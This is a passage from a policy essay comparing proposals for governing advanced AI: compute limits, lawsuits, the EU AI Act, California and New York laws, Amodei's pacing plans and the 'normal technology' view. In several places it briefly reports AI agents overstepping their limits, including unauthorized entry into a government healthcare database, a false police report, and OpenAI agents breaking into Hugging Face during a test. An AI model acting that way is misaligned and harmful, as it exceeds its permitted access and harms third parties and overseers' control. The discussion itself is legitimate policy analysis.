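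The limits would also apply to AI that is plainly not superintelligent. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the proposed maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that maximum. The authors reply that a limit set at the present frontier would leave no margin for better algorithms, which could produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation. They also note that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap ships they already had. People could still run the older models.

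This is a reasonable defence of a safety margin, but it changes the proposal. A treaty with these numbers would freeze general-purpose AI at about the level existing when it took effect, and leave only specialized AI free to advance. The permission to keep running old models also depended on a judgement, made in August 2025, that existing AI could do little to help build superintelligence. By June 2026, OpenAI was reporting early signs that AI was speeding up AI development. If that continues, inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as how developers train them, which the proposal itself describes as more invasive.

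### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in state court in San Francisco, seeking a halt to frontier AI development, which neither Congress nor any treaty had imposed. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) names Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and Heat Initiative as plaintiffs, and the fourth is the Alliance for Secure AI. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the health or enjoyment of the community.

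EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of filing. The order would also bar them from letting AI by itself conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes executives who have warned of catastrophe, and cites a securities filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also lists actions by AI agents, such as getting into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and sending a false report to the Philadelphia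 police. It argues that these incidents show the companies have no reliable way to control their systems.

The order would stop progress at the present frontier, so the judge would not have to define superintelligence but would have to decide what "more capable" means. A new model might be better at chemistry and worse at translation, and even an ordinary upgrade could breach the order. The order would also bind only five developers, leaving Chinese laboratories and other American ones free to continue. And a judge might agree that the past incidents were unlawful but not that they justify stopping all further development, since most did far less damage than the catastrophe the plaintiffs fear.

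Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Eight states that sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users also want to stop it from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Florida has asked a judge to forbid new OpenAI models without outside oversight. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same business law that the nonprofits used, but concentrates on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. This is a conventional claim that a company was careless, and a court could respond by ordering better safeguards.

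Ordinary law can also work against a slowdown. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that a group of AI users from California and Florida has sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, arguing that the companies broke antitrust law when they announced a joint slowdown. The same companies also face a suit for developing AI too fast. Congress could resolve the conflict by setting the limit itself, because companies that obey a federal statute are not conspiring with their competitors.

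## The case for one set of rules that tightens as capability grows

Supporters of a graduated regime would write one legal framework and make its duties heavier as models become more capable. They see no separate thing to govern, because if superintelligence arrives, it will probably be the next model, or the one after that, from a company that already sells models. They expect every attempt to regulate superintelligence separately to have the same kind of trouble as OpenAI's single dividing line, which has become about three layers, and MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict many models that nobody calls superintelligent.

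Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes his complaint that people treat it as something that either happens or doesn't. Anthropic has for years used AI to write code that filters training data, without causing alarm. At the other extreme, a future model might build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls that "full RSI" and thinks no company should attempt it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters in November wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement. If Amodei is right, a ban would have to specify how much help from AI is too much.

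Governments often set thresholds for things that vary by degree. LawAI, a legal research institute, made this point in comments on a draft California report and added that thresholds help keep rules proportionate. Sweden, for example, sets one blood-alcohol limit for drunk driving and another, five times higher, for gross drunk driving, and the same police enforce both.

### The European Union's AI Act

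The AI Act is the fullest existing example of a graduated regime, although capability matters in only half of it. The other half depends on what people use AI for, so the maker of a crude program that ranks job applicants has heavier duties than the maker of a much cleverer one that suggests recipes. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed several dates in July. The Act now has these main steps:

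| What the step covers | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses, such as social scoring | Complete ban | 2 February 2025 (two added bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | Risk management, suitable data, logs, human oversight, a conformity check before sale | 2 December 2027 (inside regulated products: 2 August 2028) |
| Chatbots and generated content | Telling people that they are dealing with AI; marking AI-made content | 2 August 2026 (marking by older systems: 2 December 2026) |
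| General-purpose models | Technical documents, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 (older models: 2 August 2027) |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | All of the above duties for models, plus testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Same dates |

The added bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

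The steps for models depend on capability, which the EU estimates mainly from training compute. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning it is capable enough to do large-scale harm. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the presumption is wrong. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, and €35 million or 7% for prohibited uses, whichever is higher in each case. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a general-purpose model off the market.

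The EU's AI Act has no class above systemic risk, so a superintelligence would be in the same class as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks becomes heavier as models become more capable, without any change in the law. Safeguards that are good enough for a chatbot would not be good enough for a model that could copy itself onto other computers. The Act's preamble mentions models that replicate themselves or train other models, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of systemic-risk models includes loss of control among the risks to assess. A supporter of the graduated view can therefore argue that Europe already regulates superintelligence through one open-ended duty in a general AI law.

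The 2026 amendment delayed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, where the delay is 16 months, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that duties already in force for general-purpose models did not change. The amendment also made the EU's AI Office the only supervisor of systems whose model and application come from the same company, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. Legislators wanted to give companies more time to prepare, and were not adopting OpenAI's theory. But until December 2027 Europe will have strict duties for the most capable models and rather few for ordinary uses, which is fairly close to what OpenAI recommends.

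A more serious weakness is that the EU's AI Act may not cover models that nobody sells. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. A laboratory that kept its best model in-house to build better ones would have a good argument that it fell outside the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and does cover models that developers use internally. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and they must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with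 annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers.

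SB 53 largely lets companies set the stricter rules for more capable models. Anthropic describes its framework under the law as a tiered system for evaluating models' capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Safeguards are supposed to become stricter at higher tiers, but Anthropic decides where each tier begins and can revise the tiers if it publishes the change and its reasons.

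Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to the same class of large developers as SB 53, gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine would be 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this class, and a much smaller share for the leading laboratories.

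Neither state can stop a release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of American state bills and foreign laws, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes a little further. Under it, licensed outside bodies would assess whether "very large" frontier developers are managing catastrophic risk well enough.

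### Amodei's essays of June, September and November 2026

In three essays published in 2026, Amodei called for much more than these states require. Over the year, he went from proposing that a government could step in when a model is released to proposing that it could step in earlier, during training.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei (2026) explained why he had so far asked for little beyond disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He thought the risks were now plain, above all because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. He wanted testing like the Federal Aviation Administration's, with a model's release "blocked or reversed" if it failed. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published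 its own federal plan, in which the evaluator could not block anything.

Anthropic (2026) developed this idea in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The proposed law would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Every six months they would publish a risk report, which an independent evaluator would publicly review. Anthropic was less definite about blocking releases and gave legislators several options. An agency might ban further releases itself, or it might have to persuade a court. It might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk and allowed to intervene only if, for instance, the evaluator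 found a significant danger or lacked enough access.

By September, Amodei was more worried about the speed of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed on by democratic governments and their companies, and then coordination with authoritarian states. He did not want to halt training. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought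 an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

This is probably the best argument for raising duties gradually. A strict rule does more good once researchers can use the delay it causes to learn something, and starting with the strictest rules may use up political support and research time before either can achieve much.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation at the end of November. He still rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Under these principles, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the same access as an employee would check that the safety measures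 worked as the company described. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined procedure meant to prevent secretive or arbitrary decisions.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on self-improvement. After producing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

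The fifth is pacing the frontier as a whole. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei considered two methods: limiting the computing power used for AI research, and blocking models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He prefers blocking models because it gives developers a reason to work on safety. New legislation could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently CAISI under a new name, decide when to block a model.

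Anthropic has begun with a less strict version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days, not 60 to 90, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to the same article, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

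### One model as it grows

Suppose a start-up with offices in Paris and San Francisco trains a series of increasingly large models called Alder. The first takes 5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The AI Act places no duties on a model of that size as such, but if the start-up sells a chatbot based on it, the start-up must make clear to users that the chatbot is a machine. A version that ranks job applicants will have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. No American frontier law applies.

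The second Alder takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and counts as a general-purpose model in Europe, so the start-up has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The third, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is presumed to have systemic risk. The start-up must also notify the Commission, test whether the model can be made to misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If Congress had enacted Anthropic's June framework and the start-up had grown rich enough to be covered, it would also need an independent evaluator.

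Training the fourth Alder takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so SB 53 applies, as does the RAISE Act from January if the company's revenue is above $500 million. According to the Federation of American Scientists, officials may also ask to see the model for up to 30 days before release if it scores high enough on the government's secret cyber benchmark and the company has joined the voluntary federal scheme.

The fifth Alder takes 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train and can do most of the work of building the sixth. The AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act create no new class of duties at this point, although the company's existing duties to assess risk would become more demanding. Under Amodei's November plan, the company would also have to assess the risks as training began, accept evaluators in its offices, and wait two or three months before letting the fifth model work on the sixth. The agency could refuse to let the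 company train the sixth at all. If the sixth would be superintelligent, the same rules would apply, with a longer wait or a firmer refusal.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

When duties increase in many steps, putting one threshold in the wrong place usually does less harm. If a single threshold separates no special duties from full licensing, a company just above it has a strong reason to redesign its model or hire lawyers, and a dangerous model just below it faces no special duties. Under the AI Act, a developer that trains a model with just under 10²⁵ FLOP still has to document it, and one that uses slightly more doesn't need a licence. A graduated regime creates more thresholds to argue about, and critics dispute whether training compute measures the right thing, but most of these decisions have smaller consequences.

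A sudden jump in capability is harder to deal with. Legislators usually add a step after seeing a reason for it at the step below, so they need time between the first warning and the danger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, quoted in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024), pointed out that if capabilities escalate very rapidly, the evidence from early warnings will have less time to affect research and decisions. Amodei's essays show how short that time can be. They moved from tests before release to a power to stop training in under six months, while the RAISE Act will have taken about a year to go from the governor's signature to taking effect.

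The usual answer is to let an agency tighten the rules without waiting for a legislature. The European Commission can already change the 10²⁵ figure by a faster procedure, and Amodei's agency could extend the waiting period. His proposal would also take effect automatically whenever a much better model appeared. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait means that six generations take at least 360 days, however fast the rest of the work becomes. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the minimum is only 84 days. Häggström (2026) also imagines six more generations in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate.

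The likely delay is smaller than the minimum suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. A few months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. A delay that long would require a longer wait or, as Lifland prefers, limits on computing power for AI research.

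Economic theory gives some support to limiting speed instead of setting one fixed barrier. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn about a technology by scaling it up and by letting time pass, but the regulator does not know how quickly either kind of learning works. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive cap on how fast the technology can grow gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

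Amodei's waiting period sets a minimum time between steps but does not limit their size, so it is not quite a cap of that kind. Unless the agency intervened, a model far better than its predecessor would face the same 60 days as one that was only significantly better. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a yearly limit on the growth of capability, which was closer to the theorem but would require an agreed way to measure capability.

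### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a way to avoid much of this measuring. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, they argued that the law should regulate the few large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than models or uses. The rules would cover a company based on something like its total spending on AI research and development, regardless of any one model's properties.

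They argue partly that training compute is a poor guide to danger now that developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used. They also argue that many of the risks come from how a company behaves, including how it guards its models against theft, what it lets them do internally, and whether its managers listen to bad news. Financial regulators supervise a bank as a whole and do not wait for it to launch a dangerous product. In September, Amodei also compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks.

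This helps with sudden jumps in capability. If a model turns out to be far more capable than anyone expected, a supervisor who is already on site doesn't have to establish that it has crossed a threshold or wait for the company to sell it. The imagined start-up's legal status would not change with the fifth Alder, because the company would have been under supervision for years.

The drawback is that a company's size can be a poor guide to what it is building. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that Sutskever founded in 2024, announced that superintelligence would be its first product. A company that followed this plan might have no revenue, and so not count as a large developer under SB 53, until it had succeeded. A test based on research spending would cover it sooner, but would still miss a small group that found a cheap method or stole a finished model. Anthropic's framework covers only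 developers that meet both a compute test and a financial one, so it exempts more small firms than either test alone would, but also misses more dangerous ones. A law that covered developers meeting either test would miss fewer dangerous firms but regulate more small ones.

Regulating companies also determines only who has duties. Legislators would still need some kind of graduated steps to set how much a supervisor may demand as a company's models improve.

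### Whether the top step is a separate regime

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, thinks that Amodei's testing and pacing principles together come close to a "license to train". An agency could forbid a company to train a model because safeguards had fallen behind capabilities, even if there was no imminent danger. In an earlier newsletter on Amodei's essay, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), Parekh notes that the whole plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A handful of companies would therefore have resident inspectors, compulsory waits and a regulator able to stop their research. This arrangement is hard to distinguish from the upper tier of a two-tier approach, even if one statute contains both tiers.

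Graduated rules still require a contested line when an agency must decide whether to allow a training run or stop it, because that decision cannot be adjusted by degrees as a duty can. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects disputed judgements to be unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. Applying lighter rules to less capable systems can give the agency experience and data before it has to make such a decision, but cannot make the decision gradual.

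Some differences remain. In the two-tier approach, an international authority might first deal with a developer when its system was already dangerous, whereas Amodei's agency would have tested the company's earlier models. Ordinary law would also still apply to the most capable systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A court could therefore make a frontier developer pay damages for something the regulator had approved.

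The larger disagreement is about how to treat less capable systems. The EU regulates hiring software because of its effects on applicants, however simple the software is. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's framework impose nothing on developers below their compute thresholds, so the American versions begin at or above the EU's highest step. A government that copied either design could say it had one set of rules that tightens with capability, but only the European design would add much to the regulation of the AI most people use.

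## The case that AI is a normal technology and needs no separate regime

The two-tier, prohibitionist and graduated proposals all put special duties on AI above some level of capability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly regulate what people do with AI, and should put more effort into helping society withstand harm from it. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

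When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology," they mean that it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed daily life enormously, but over decades and under human control. OpenAI later used the phrase for the slower of its two forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they warned that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to agree with them.

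"AI as Normal Technology" does not advocate deregulation. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that its argument does not extend to laws against the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes.

### Why capable AI may spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into methods, applications and adoption. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. The large language model is a method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Much later, people might expect all their software to fit their personal needs. A laboratory can improve a method in months, but the later stages depend on customers, managers and regulators.

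Applications take time to develop because developers often have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades. A car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand the practice only gradually.

Adoption can be slow even when a product seems ready. Epic, an American health-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about new tools. Organizations may also have to rearrange their work before they benefit from a technology.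 Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project, whose members expect superintelligence soon, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that such figures would only rise. It also argued that the boldest users determine how quickly AI is adopted, citing a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy AI tools.

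Both sides can be right about the doctors, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan has adopted AI even if the hospital works much as it did before. The survey and the study are consistent with a slow transformation of the economy. They are less reassuring about safety, since a bad answer can hurt a patient long before anyone reorganizes the hospital.

### Intelligence, power and control

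Narayanan and Kapoor think Bostrom was wrong to define superintelligence by comparing machines with human minds. They focus instead on power, the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI adds to those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI acting alone and people using AI.

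"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will easily beat trained people in only a few kinds of real work. AI easily beats people at chess because calculating speed decides the game. The paper predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. These predictions make the paper's theory easier to test, since an AI that regularly beat good forecasting teams by a wide margin would count against it.

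The AI Futures Project uses a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues to answer the objection that intelligence has no single scale. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it and still argue that a very capable system need not become powerful.

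Narayanan and Kapoor argue that greater capability gives AI more power, and greater power leads to loss of control. Alignment researchers mostly try to keep powerful AI under control, but Narayanan and Kapoor would stop capable AI from gaining that power. A company can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, monitor its actions, make changes reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it at a preset limit. Other programs can check its work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision.

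"AI as Normal Technology" argues against relying on the model as the main defence against misuse. It gives the example of phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether the customer is a marketer or a thief. Whether or not the thief used AI, an email filter can look for suspicious patterns, the browser can block the false website, and the employer can train its staff. The paper still supports alignment research, which has made chatbots less offensive and can discourage casual criminals, but not as the main defence.

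"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that companies will keep control of their AI, partly because mistakes are expensive. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and led the market when the paper appeared, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its unit. The paper concedes that social media went differently. Proving that a recommendation algorithm harmed somebody is hard, so companies paid little for the damage and regulators were slow to act. The paper proposes that regulators correct such failures sector by sector. It also leaves out military AI, which is a serious gap, because an army that fears losing to a faster opponent has a strong reason to give its systems power before it can supervise them.

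### The argument for resilience

Experts disagree about whether AI will remain a normal technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect evidence to resolve the disagreement soon. They therefore recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them turned out to be wrong.

They call this approach resilience, meaning preparations that make shocks less likely to cause harm and limit the damage if they do. Much of it should be useful however AI develops. Governments can protect the free press and whistleblowers, hire technical experts, and require developers to report accidents. Hospitals and power companies can fix weaknesses in their software. People who fear superintelligence have no reason to oppose these measures.

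Nonproliferation is the main example of a measure that helps in one future and hurts in the other. It means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning the release of model weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model. If an uncontrollable superintelligence is near, this helps because governments can watch five companies more easily than five thousand. If AI is normal, the same policy gives those five companies more market power, leaves fewer outsiders able to study the models, and makes thousands of products depend on the same few systems. A flaw in one model could then affect every product that uses it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread among computers running Windows.

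Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation can last. Training methods are widely known, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making training cheaper. A government that relied on restrictions would have to keep tightening them, and one stolen model could defeat the policy. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. MIRI's draft treaty treats advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, so the two sides disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck that governments could use to restrict it.

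"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But people living near a dangerous laboratory could make a similar complaint, since the developer's belief that its product will not kill them is also one that reasonable people can reject. The principle puts a burden of proof on the regulator, but it does not follow that the developer should have none.

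### A worked example

A small table can separate disagreement about the future from disagreement about policy. It compares a normal world with an abrupt one, in which superintelligence arrives suddenly and is hard to control. The numbers are illustrative amounts of harm, so lower is better.

| Policy | Harm in the normal world | Harm in the abrupt world |
|---|---:|---:|
| Resilience, with powerful AI widely available | 10 | 1,000 |
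| Restriction to a few licensed developers | 30 | 800 |

If *p* is the probability of the abrupt world, the expected harm is 10(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p* under resilience and 30(1 − *p*) + 800*p* under restriction. The two are equal when 20(1 − *p*) = 200*p*, which gives *p* = 1/11, or about 9%. Resilience has the lower expected harm only when *p* is below that value.

The switching point is *N* / (*N* + *A*), where *N* is the extra harm that restriction does in the normal world and *A* is the harm it prevents in the abrupt one. If both figures for the abrupt world were ten times larger, the switching point would be about 1%. If restriction prevented only 20 units of harm there, perhaps because somebody soon copied the models, it would be 50%. If restriction made the abrupt world worse, no probability would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this last view. They argue that keeping control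 in a few hands encourages developers to build systems with more autonomy and access, and draws attention away from defences elsewhere. Two people who both put the chance of the abrupt world at 10% could therefore still disagree about licences.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. They call cost-benefit analysis based on such probabilities "unviable", because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to estimate *p*. Forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. If they ranged from 1% to 10%, they would fall on both sides of the 9% line, and the table would not show which option to choose.

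Refusing to use probabilities does not by itself favour resilience, though. Someone who only wanted to avoid the worse mistake would choose restriction, because needless restriction adds 20 units of harm and mistaken openness adds 200. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a policy should do no harm if its assumptions are wrong. That test rules out restriction in this example, but it also seems to rule out encouraging the release of powerful open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend such releases and want governments to be ready to change course, but a government that stops funding open models cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

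Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero, and they want research to reduce the uncertainty. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. The comparison is limited because astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and had years to measure the asteroid's path, while a government waiting for better evidence about AI doesn't know how long it can safely wait.

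### AI research and harms that need no adoption

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat fast progress in methods as largely beside the point, because they expect most benefits and risks to come from deployment. Rapid gains in test scores therefore do not refute their argument. AI used in AI research is a harder case, because the laboratory is both developer and customer. The AI Futures Project notes that laboratories are skilled users of AI and face little regulation, so the obstacles that delay adoption in a hospital hardly apply to them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of research to increase gradually. The project's members agree that there will be no sudden break, but they say the increase can be continuous and still very steep.

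In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities will then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing frontier AI development. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, followed with 23 recommendations, including joint guidelines with China for managing rapid growth in capability. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology could support some of this work as insurance, since preparing an option to slow down doesn't restrict AI now.

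Harm by attackers is another difficulty for this case. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about slow economic change but rejected its conclusions about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in their reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They argue that the risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers. In cybersecurity, they say, programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well because they have better access to their own systems.

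Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the transition to be smooth. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies have weak defences, and the two would pay experts to attack these institutions' systems with AI and report what they find. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organization RAND, also argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy.

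Laboratory accidents fit the theory less well. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that an AI would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with serious decisions, and that literal-minded or reckless systems would fail along the way. But OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal security test (Riemer and Peter, 2026, *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*). Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped them, which supports the case for resilience, but rules that apply only when a company sells or uses a product would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

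### Common ground and later changes

The two camps had already looked for points of agreement. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, whose *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft.

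All of them agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed such a system within ten years. They did not expect this, and thought people would outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also repeated that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

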